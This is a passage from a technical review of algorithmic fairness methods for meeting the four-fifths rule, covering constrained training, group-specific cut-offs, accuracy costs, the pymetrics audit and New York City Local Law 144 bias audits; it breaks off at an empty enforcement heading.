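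Suppose a classifier selects 30% of women and 50% of men. It misses the four-fifths condition by 0.1, but the stand-in gives a shortfall of 0.3. The program uses the stand-in's gradient to change the weights, but raises the penalty by an amount based on the true shortfall of 0.1. Once the true rates meet the condition, the penalty stops rising, even if the stand-in still shows a shortfall. An inaccurate stand-in can make training less efficient, but the true rates still determine whether the rule has been met.

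The result is again a random mixture of classifiers. Cotter and colleagues proved that the mixture needs at most one more classifier than there are conditions. A four-fifths rule that applies in both directions sets two conditions, so the mixture needs at most three classifiers.

In Lohaus and colleagues' tests, this was the only method that matched SearchFair. On CelebA it reduced the difference to 5 points with a straight boundary and 1 point with a curved one. It required carefully choosing the number of passes through the training data, between 1,000 and 5,000.

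By default, it calculated each change from a batch of 200 records. In the Adult data, a batch that size has about 65 women, and an ordinary classifier selects about five of them. Selecting one more or one fewer changes the measured selection rate by a fifth, so a program that sets the penalty from single batches relies on a very noisy estimate.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) also uses a smooth stand-in, though a nonconvex one. Such a curve can follow the step more closely than a straight line can, but training is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution.

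### A range that every group must fall into

The method above needs a separate condition for each pair of groups. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, L. Elisa Celis and colleagues (2019) instead require every group's selection rate to fall within one range. If all the rates are between 0.8 × a and a, the lowest is at least 80% of the highest. With a = 30%, for example, every group's rate must be between 24% and 30%. The program tries a series of values for a, finds the most accurate classifier for each, and keeps the best.

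This matches the Uniform Guidelines' comparison with the highest group, however many groups there are. For each range, the best classifier selects a person if

P(favorable label | x) + Σ λ_z × P(z | x) / π_z ≥ 1/2

where the sum runs over the groups, π_z is each group's share of the population, and λ_z is positive for groups whose rate must rise and negative for groups whose rate must fall. If the features do not include the protected attribute, the classifier uses only the probability that a person with those features belongs to each group. The method depends on good estimates of these probabilities. If they are wrong, the actual selection rates can fall outside the range.

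### From training records to new applicants

A classifier that meets the four-fifths rule in training can fail it on new data, even if the applicant population has not changed. Training for accuracy usually settles on the lowest ratio allowed, because a higher one would cause more errors. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the ratio measured in a new sample will fall below 0.8 about half the time by chance.

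How far below depends on the selection rates. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√[(1 − r0)/(n0 × r0) + (1 − r1)/(n1 × r1)]

where n0 and n1 are the sizes of the groups. With 1,000 new applicants in each group and a true ratio of 0.8, this gives the following ranges:

| r1 | r0 | Range that contains 95% of measured ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.73 to 0.88 |
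| 20% | 16% | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.42 to 1.53 |

Overfitting adds to the problem, because the program chooses weights that meet the condition on the training records, and they may do so partly by chance. More flexible classifiers can fit more of these chance patterns. On the COMPAS data, SearchFair, set to equalize selection rates in training, left a difference of 7 points on the test records with a curved boundary and 3 points with a straight one. With the covariance limit set to zero in training, the gap between the groups' average distances was still 0.24 on the test records. On the German credit data, with 700 training records, SearchFair's difference was 4 to 5 points, about the same as with no limit. Lohaus and colleagues suspect overfitting there too.

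Agarwal and colleagues allow for sampling error by loosening the conditions slightly during training. This keeps the program from rejecting a fair classifier that looks unfair by chance, but it also admits some classifiers that miss the target. An employer whose classifier must meet the target on new data has to tighten the conditions instead.

Cotter and colleagues (2019) proposed another remedy in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They train the classifier on one set of records and adjust the penalty for violating the fairness condition using selection rates on a second set. A classifier that meets the condition only by fitting chance patterns in the first set will probably fail on the second, and the penalty will keep rising. In their experiments, this method made classifiers more likely to meet the conditions on new data,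 but it leaves fewer records for training.

A safety margin works well when selection rates are high. With 1,000 applicants in each group and a selection rate of 50% in the group selected more often, aiming for an impact ratio of about 0.87 gives a 95% chance of measuring at least 0.8. At low rates no margin is large enough, because even a classifier whose true selection rate is 5% for both groups will fail the four-fifths rule in about one sample in four.

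## What meeting the threshold costs in accuracy, and who bears it, 2017 to 2026

Most methods that raise an impact ratio also lower accuracy, by a fraction of a percentage point in some cases and by everything the classifier had learned in others. Some of that loss comes from the method and some from the requirement itself, and from 2017 researchers worked out how much no method can avoid. Giving each group its own cut-off reaches any ratio with the least loss of accuracy, but it openly treats people differently because of a protected attribute. Group-blind classifiers usually lose more accuracy for the same ratio, and they can reject members of the group they are supposed to help.

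### The lowest possible cost

Let η be the chance that a person has the favorable label, given the person's features and group. Selecting that person is correct with probability η, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − η. A classifier that aims only for accuracy therefore selects everyone with an η of at least 1/2. Reversing one of its decisions loses

|2η − 1|

expected correct decisions. Rejecting someone with a 95% chance loses 0.9 of a correct decision, while rejecting someone with a 52% chance loses only 0.04. If the classifier selects women less often than men, the cheapest correction reverses the closest calls. It selects women just below 1/2 and rejects men just above it.

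This gives each group its own cut-off. Whatever share of women a rule selects, it makes the fewest errors by choosing the women with the highest η, and the same is true of men. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved on this basis that two cut-offs are optimal under the p-percent rule for any p. They also describe how to find them. The program scores each possible reversal by how much it reduces the shortfall, (p/100) × r1 − r0, for each correct decision lost:

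- selecting a rejected woman: 1 / [n0 × (1 − 2η)]
- rejecting a selected man: (p/100) / [n1 × (2η − 1)]

Here n0 and n1 are the numbers of women and men. The program then makes the reversals, highest score first, until the classifier meets the rule.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. The men's chances range evenly from 0 to 1 and the women's from 0 to 2/3. A single cut-off of 0.5 selects half the men and a quarter of the women. The cheapest corrections are:

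| Target | Cut-off for women | Cut-off for men | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 250 | 500 | 0.50 | 1,458 |
| p = 80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 355 | 444 | 0.80 | 1,448 |
| p = 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 1,433 |

Meeting the four-fifths rule lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point, and equal selection rates lower it by 1.25 points. Raising the ratio of selection rates from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces accuracy less than raising it from 0.8 to 1, because the first decisions to change are for people whose chance of the predicted outcome is close to 1/2. The loss would be much larger if few people were near 1/2. If everyone's chance were either 5% or 95%, each reversal would lose 0.9 of a correct decision on average.

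When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's cut-off moves further, because reversing one decision changes its selection rate more. In Zafar and colleagues' Bank data, the group selected more often was about a twentieth the size of the other. At p = 80, the correction that loses the least accuracy would raise the smaller group's cut-off about 16 times as far as it lowered the larger group's.

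Menon and Williamson derived a more general rule, similar to Celis and colleagues', that also covers classifiers without access to the protected attribute. It selects a person if

η(x) > c + λ × (g(x) − b)

where η(x) is the chance of a favorable label given the available features, c is the ordinary cut-off, g(x) is the chance that someone with those features belongs to group 1, and λ and b are settings. If the classifier knows the group, g(x) is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to two cut-offs. Otherwise the cut-off varies from person to person, and is higher for people whose features are more typical of group 1.

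The loss from enforcing the rule is the average of |η(x) − c| over the whole population, with people whose decision stays the same counted as zero. The loss is zero if the ordinary classifier already meets the required ratio, so it tends to be small when the features that predict the label reveal little about the group.

Menon and Williamson also turned the formula into a practical method. They combined one logistic regression that predicts the label with another that predicts the group. On the German credit data, this method made fewer errors than the covariance limit when they required nearly equal selection rates. A user can change λ without retraining either model.

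### Bail decisions in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated what would be lost by requiring equal rates across racial groups in judges' pretrial detention decisions. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. A model that did not use race predicted each defendant's chance of arrest for a violent crime within two years. The researchers compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data.

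A single cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, so the release rates were 60% and 82% and the impact ratio was 0.73. The best rule for detaining both groups at the same rate used a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white defendants. The single cut-off would have released 17% of the people this rule detained, and the rule released an equal number of higher-risk defendants in their place. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that the rule would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%.

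They also tried a weaker requirement, equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, which raised estimated violent crime by only 4%. They did not test the four-fifths rule, but it should raise violent crime far less than full equality would, because the release ratio was already 0.73 and the decisions that add the least crime are reversed first.

The 9% estimate treats arrests as an accurate record of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the model overestimates their risk and the true figure is lower. The estimate also leaves out any long-term effects of detention.

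Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that Feldman and colleagues' repair loses the least accuracy possible only when it is applied to risk scores, not to individual features. Repairing a score keeps people within each group ranked by how likely they are to have the favorable label. Repairing each feature separately can change that ranking when a classifier combines the features.

### How group-blind training uses proxies

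A group-blind classifier cannot apply a different cut-off to each group. To raise women's selection rate, it has to favor features that are more common among women, even if those features are irrelevant to the job. Lipton and colleagues argue that this uses the features as proxies for group membership, and is less accurate and less fair than openly setting separate cut-offs.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired only on work experience, and an applicant with a little over ten years had an even chance. Men averaged 11 years and women five. The records also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average among women. Lipton and colleagues used Zafar and colleagues' public code to train a classifier with the covariance limit. The classifier nearly equalized the hiring rates, with an impact ratio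 of 1.05, by favoring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost offers they would have received under the old practice, while some long-haired men with less experience gained offers.

Lipton and colleagues' second example uses real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so they simulated discrimination by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country of origin and research interests, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. An ordinary classifier had an impact ratio of 0.714. The covariance limit could raise it only to 0.776, short of four-fifths. Separate cut-offs reached 0.783 with the same accuracy, and about 1 with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

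The covariance limit changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, five of them women. These women's other features resembled those of male applicants. Separate cut-offs would not have rejected these women, since lowering the women's cut-off cannot turn a woman's admission into a rejection.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The protected attribute was sex in the income and credit card data and marital status in the rest. The last column gives the ratio that separate cut-offs reached at the same accuracy as the covariance limit:

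| Data | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: ratio | Covariance limit: accuracy | Covariance limit: ratio | Separate cut-offs: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85% | 0.31 | 85% | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank marketing | 89% | 0.82 | 89% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 82% | 0.88 | 74% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee attrition | 87% | 0.65 | 86% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer attrition | 80% | 0.49 | 79% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

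Three of the five datasets failed the four-fifths rule at first, and the covariance limit fixed only one of them. But Zafar and colleagues had reached nearly equal selection rates on the Adult data, so the 0.29 may reflect this particular run more than group-blind training. Lipton and colleagues blame the method's approximate limit on disparity.

Their general argument, which does not depend on these runs, is that a separate cut-off for each group is at least as accurate as a group-blind rule that selects the same share of each group, because the cut-offs choose the people with the highest η in each group. Even the best group-blind rule has to depart from the order of η within a group. For example, when c and b are 0.5 and λ is 0.2 in Menon and Williamson's formula, a woman with a 52% chance of a favorable label, whose features belong to a man 80% of the time, faces a cut-off of 0.56 and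 is rejected. A woman with a 48% chance, whose features belong to a man 20% of the time, faces a cut-off of 0.44 and is selected.

The main objection to separate cut-offs is that employers may not be allowed to use them. US law has expressly banned them for employment-related tests since 1991, and in other settings they may count as disparate treatment. For an organisation that may not use the protected attribute, or does not know it, the relevant comparison is with other group-blind rules. The optimality proof also assumes that the chances are known exactly, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative data can make them hard to estimate.

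They respond that hiding the attribute changes little. If the other features reveal everyone's sex, a flexible enough group-blind classifier can reproduce separate cut-offs for men and women exactly, and they see no reason for the law to view it more favorably than separate cut-offs. Group-blind training also gives an employer a reason to collect features that predict sex but not performance, since these make parity easier to reach. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) raises a related concern about incentives. An admissions program trained this way would favor applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning, including women.

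### Levelling down

The correction that loses the least accuracy usually takes favorable decisions away from the better-off group. Selection rates can be equal at any level, from nobody to everyone, and a program that maximises accuracy uses the level that produces the fewest errors. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the better-off group's loss levelling down when it is not necessary for the other group's gain.

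They showed this with two popular software toolkits. In Fairlearn's introductory example, which applies Agarwal and colleagues' reduction to the Adult data, equalising selection rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Reweighing in the AIF360 toolkit produced the same pattern on the German credit data. Users may not notice, because fairness reports usually give only the difference between the groups, not each group's rate.

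As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum selection rate for every group. Lowering the men's rate does not help meet this requirement. On the Adult training data, raising the minimum increased the women's rate until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. This "levelling up" typically loses more accuracy than ordinary methods that reach the same difference in selection rates between groups.

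In the example with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the numbers of correct decisions lost are:

| Correction | Lost at p = 80 | Lost at p = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest combination | 10.5 | 25.0 |
| More women, same number of men | 15.0 | 41.7 |
| Fewer men, same number of women | 35.2 | 62.5 |

Protecting the men reduces the number of correct decisions out of 2,000 by a further 4.5 under the four-fifths rule and by a further 16.7 under full parity. An employer who has to meet only the four-fifths rule can therefore avoid levelling down with a fairly small loss of accuracy, at least in this example.

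The objection is strongest where favorable decisions are not scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the example of cancer screening, where missing more cancers among white patients does nothing for Black patients. But if an employer has 50 vacancies to fill, hiring more women means hiring fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking an advantage away can be justified when resources are limited or the advantage was unfair to begin with. Few colleges, for instance, could afford to fund every team as generously as their leading men's teams. They object that fairness software levels down by default, without anyone having argued that it is justified.

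Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured which groups gain and lose under eight methods. They combined five datasets with four types of classifier, giving 32 tasks with one protected attribute and 12 with several, and ran each method 20 times on each task. Across the 256 pairings of a method with a single-attribute task, the better-off group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. The other group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%.

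Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, in contrast to studies of image classifiers in which fairness methods made every group worse off. The gains and losses do not cancel exactly. With reweighing, the better-off group's average selection rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6%, while the other group's rose from 34.8% to 38.5%. The ratio of these averages rose from 0.71 to 0.86, although individual tasks could still fall below 0.8. Some of the additional selections were also mistakes according to the recorded labels. The selection rate among disadvantaged-group members with unfavorable labels rose significantly in 60.9% of combinations.

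When Chen and colleagues applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, the better-off group's selection rate did not change, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The total selection rate rose by only about one percentage point on average. This approach again requires treating people differently according to their group.

### Comparisons across methods

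If separate cut-offs are optimal in theory, more complicated methods should not beat them in practice. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from US census surveys. They required similar error rates across racial groups rather than similar selection rates, so their results are only indirect evidence about the four-fifths rule.

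Earlier comparisons often gave different methods different underlying models, so a method could look fairer at a given accuracy just because its model was better. To separate the method's effect from the model's quality, Cruz and Hardt took each finished model and chose new cut-offs for each group to maximise accuracy, with no fairness requirement. This step, which they call unprocessing, measures how good the model's scores are. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted its cut-offs to meet each level of fairness.

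That one model matched or beat all the others at every level. The others included Zemel and colleagues' representations, which lost a lot of accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, which did better but took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Cruz and Hardt tested tables of personal data, where standard models may already come close to the best possible predictions. They did not test images or text.

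*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested fairness methods on images and on models that combine images and language. Carefully tuned ordinary training often did as well as specialised fairness methods, and no method was best on every dataset. Training on randomly altered copies of the images improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. This is consistent with the minimum loss of accuracy derived above, which applies to the best possible predictor. A classifier that falls short of that can improve in both respects.

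Language models have not replaced conventional methods for making predictions from tabular data fairer. Fairness methods for language models typically change the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples in it. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a large comparison, found that conventional methods consistently did better.

Rankings of methods also depend on how researchers prepare and divide the data. Friedler and colleagues found that results changed with the random split into training and test records, and Schelter and colleagues found that the choice of data-cleaning method affected how well an intervention worked. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) prepared the Bank data in several ways and ranked the same classifiers each time. Rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75 between versions. Rankings by equality of error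 rates had an average correlation of only 0.04, so the fairest classifier in one version could be among the least fair in another. The rankings were just as unstable for Friedler and colleagues' set of methods.

Small groups make such comparisons especially unreliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that a fixed limit on differences in selection rates flagged one small group in roughly half of 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) found that error rates within groups varied widely between training runs even when the overall error rate was similar. *Through the Data Management Lens*, which had reported stable results across splits, also found that most methods performed about as well with small training sets as with large ones. However, those tests used the Adult data, which includes thousands of men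 and thousands of women.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the income cutoff that defines the favorable label. When few people earn more than the cutoff, as with the Adult data's $50,000, a classifier selects few people from either group. The difference in selection rates then cannot be very large, and correcting it reverses fewer decisions. This may help explain why Ding and colleagues found larger losses with a lower cutoff.

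### When the labels are biased

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, a fairer classifier may look less accurate while making better decisions.

Suppose men and women are equally well qualified, and in both groups the chance that an applicant is qualified ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Past managers wrongly recorded a quarter of the qualified women, chosen at random, as unqualified. A woman's chance of a favorable label is then only three quarters of her chance of being qualified. With equal numbers of men and women, the results are:

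| Rule | Women selected | Men selected | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 33.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| Cheapest rule at p = 80 | 37.8% | 47.3% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Cheapest rule at p = 100 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Equal rates, men's cut-off unchanged | 50.0% | 50.0% | 71.9% | 75.0% |

In this case the labels are biased, so each step toward equality lowers measured accuracy while raising real accuracy. The rule with the highest real accuracy therefore has the lowest measured accuracy. At p = 100, the rule that loses the least measured accuracy does not fully correct the bias, because it still uses the biased labels to decide how many people to select, and so selects too few from both groups.

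Suppose instead that the managers recorded everyone correctly and that women's chances of being qualified really range only from 0 to 0.75. The records would look exactly the same, but the first column of accuracies would be the true one, and equal selection rates would lower accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can tell from the records alone which case is real. That takes outside evidence about how the labels were produced, such as an independent check of people whom the managers rejected.

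If the races are equally likely to re-offend, as Johndrow and Lum assume, at least part of the increase in violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated from the Broward County records would come from errors in those records.

Even when bias is certain, equal selection rates correct it fully only in special cases. In the example, the managers' mistakes were random, so the women with the highest recorded chances were still the best qualified. That would not be true if the managers had undervalued a particular skill. If the bias explained only half of the gap in the labels, equal rates would overcorrect.

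Cruz and Hardt also say that when labels contain errors, a fairness requirement can help by making the model learn more about small subgroups, and they cite research in which this improved overall performance. Some of their own fairness-constrained models were more accurate on test data than ordinary ones, but they note that those models also used much more computing time.

### Testing whether a fairer algorithm exists

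A company defending a low impact ratio may claim that any fairer algorithm would be less accurate. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of that claim. The test matters mainly in the last step of a disparate-impact case, the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

The analyst first chooses measures of accuracy and unfairness and decides how large an improvement to look for. Suppose the current algorithm is 80% accurate for each group and its selection rates differ by 10 percentage points. The analyst might look for an alternative that is at least as accurate for both groups and reduces the difference by a fifth, to 8 points. The test starts from the assumption that no such alternative exists, and proceeds as follows:

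1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a promising alternative, by any suitable method.
3. Compare the alternative with the current algorithm on the test set, and calculate a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this convincing if no real improvement were possible. The calculation uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test records to estimate how much the results vary by chance.
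4. Repeat with new random divisions and take the median p-value.
5. Conclude that a better algorithm exists if the median is below half the chosen significance level, or 0.025 for a 5% test.

Testing on separate records guards against overfitting, and repeating the test over different random splits makes cheating harder. Otherwise, an analyst who wanted to prove a company wrong could try many splits and report only the most favorable result. Auerbach and colleagues proved that using the median result lowers the chance of a false finding in that situation.

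The analyst can also restrict which alternatives count, for example to those that select no more people than the current algorithm or that do not use the protected attribute. Requiring that accuracy not fall in either group rules out alternatives that achieve equality by making worse predictions for one of them. The test measures unfairness as a difference, so the ratio used in the four-fifths rule has to be checked separately.

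Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enroll patients in an intensive care-management program. They found that a different algorithm could be much fairer without being less accurate. They could not establish that accuracy could improve substantially without a loss of fairness.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The test may find no improvement because the current algorithm is already as good as possible, because the sample is too small, or because the analyst did not search well enough for an alternative. The test also relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, as do the other estimates of lost accuracy.

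## Impact ratios in hiring and lending systems, 2018 to 2026

Most of the evidence about impact ratios in systems in use comes from vendors' statements, audits that New York City requires, and a few companies that gave outsiders access to their models or data. In the largest of these datasets, which covers 4.2 million job applications, the overall ratios for Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants were all at least 0.9. But when researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten.

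### Repair as packaged software

In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced AIF360, IBM's free Python toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. They wanted to make methods from fairness research easier for companies to use. The toolkit includes Feldman and colleagues' repair under the name Disparate Impact Remover.

The packaged version is narrower than the original. According to *BiMi Sheets*, which documents version 0.6.1, it accepts only protected attributes with two values, while Feldman and colleagues had repaired data for four groups at once. (The sheet also says that the remover changes labels, but the repair changes features.)

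This limit can hide a low ratio. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of Black and Asian applicants and selects 20% of the Black applicants, 40% of the Asian applicants and 30% of the white applicants. If the employer merges the first two groups to make the attribute binary, both resulting groups have a selection rate of 30% and the ratio is 1. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the employer would compare the Black rate with the Asian rate and get a ratio of 0.5.

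IBM recommends the toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Hiring and lending fit that description, but the toolkit's availability is not evidence that any employer or lender uses the remover in live decisions. The hiring vendors that have described their methods use a different approach.

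### What hiring vendors said

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues surveyed companies that sell algorithmic assessments of job applicants. They started with 322 recruitment companies and kept the 18 that had an English-language website, assessed candidates with predictive technology and gave enough information to be classified. In April 2019 they read everything on those websites, including white papers and recorded webinars.

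Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance in their own assessments. Three of those seven, HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics, cited the four-fifths rule. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about removing bias was referring to equal outcomes and compliance with the rule.

By their own descriptions, HireVue and pymetrics train a model and test it for adverse impact. If it fails, they remove the features most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, or give them less weight, and test again. Both said this can greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. Feldman and colleagues' repair would keep those features but change their values. Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit would apply during training instead of after a failed test.

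The survey relied on what vendors chose to put on their websites, so it could not verify any of these claims. A vendor that did not mention the four-fifths rule may still have tested for it. Few vendors published evidence that their assessments predicted job performance, and an employer whose model passes the four-fifths rule may never have to produce any.

### The pymetrics audit

One of the three vendors let outsiders inspect its code. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe their audit of pymetrics in summer 2020. The company built a separate model for each job:

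1. Between 50 and 100 of the client's high-performing employees played a set of 12 online games, which measured traits such as attention to risk.
2. A support vector machine learned to distinguish these employees from a sample of other players in the company's database.
3. The program tried different sets of features, looking for the most predictive and least biased model. It measured bias on a reference group of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group.
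4. The company deployed the most accurate model that met the four-fifths rule at two cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. If no model passed, it worked with the client to redefine which employees counted as high performers, or deployed nothing.

The finished models were group-blind, since only the bias test used sex and race. The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly. They also tried to make it pass a biased model by feeding it manipulated employee data, but it either corrected the bias or failed the model. A careless or malicious data scientist could still have uploaded a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

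For one client, the auditors had both the code and the full data. That client's model met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile, but this doesn't show whether it would meet the rule for an employer who accepts only the top 10%.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results. The two sides agreed in advance that the audit would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. The auditors also did not assess whether the games predict job performance, or review the company's yearly tests on real applicants. They had no direct way to check whether the reference group resembled the people who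 would apply for a particular job.

### Ratios among real applicants

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined what happened to real applicants, using pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

They counted an application as selected if the model recommended it. For each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, they looked for an impact ratio that was both below 0.8 and statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some significant results by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

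| Group | Selected, all positions together | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Combining results across jobs can hide large differences in selection rates. Suppose the model for one job selects 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and the model for another selects 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the jobs, both groups have an overall rate of 50% and a ratio of 1, although each job has a ratio of 0.67. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published only combined results, which showed no ratio below 0.8. The Uniform Guidelines apply to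 each job separately.

The positions with adverse impact after correction received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

These results are consistent with the audit, which established that the code tested models on the reference group. A model that passes on that group can still fail on the applicants for a particular job. Some clients also had customised versions, and Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed score of 0.5 as the cutoff, whereas the company's test used two percentiles.

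About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not say whether a disparity was justified. They also did not know whom the employers finally hired.

Neither study compared pymetrics' models with versions built without the search for a fair model, so neither shows how much the search raised the ratios. No study appears to have isolated the effect of Feldman and colleagues' repair or Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit in live use.

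### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires some employers to publish their impact ratios. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

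For a tool that gives yes-or-no results, the auditor calculates the impact ratio as in the Uniform Guidelines. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scores above it, called the scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. Auditors compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, although the federal guidelines do not require the combinations. They may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

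The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool.

The median is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but 15% of men and 5% of women are in the top tenth. The published ratio is 1, but the ratio for interviews is 0.33 if the employer interviews only the top tenth. *Local Law 144* (2023), which analyzes the city's proposed measures for scores, argues that they underestimate bias because they miss differences elsewhere in the distribution.

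An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without knowing which applicants were qualified, a practical advantage that *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out.

#### Published audits

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports a systematic search of employers' websites that found only 13 different audit reports. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. An employer can conclude that its tool is exempt if, for example, recruiters give the tool's output no more weight than other criteria. The 13 reports contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Employers with low ratios have more reason to decide that their tools are exempt, so the published ratios may be higher than the unpublished ones.

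For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios. An audit with 29 of 30 ratios above 0.8, for example, would have a pass rate of about 97% but still count among the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

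The audits often reveal little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different employers. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's guidance appears to merge different positions, which can conceal adverse impact, as described above. Auditors may use test data if there is too little real data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which would give every group about the same result whatever the tool did.

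Missing information about applicants is a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 42/125, or 33.6%, and the ratio would be 0.67. If all 25 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.07. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing information. In 70% of cases, the ratio could have been below 0.8. These ranges rest on the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

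#### Enforcement

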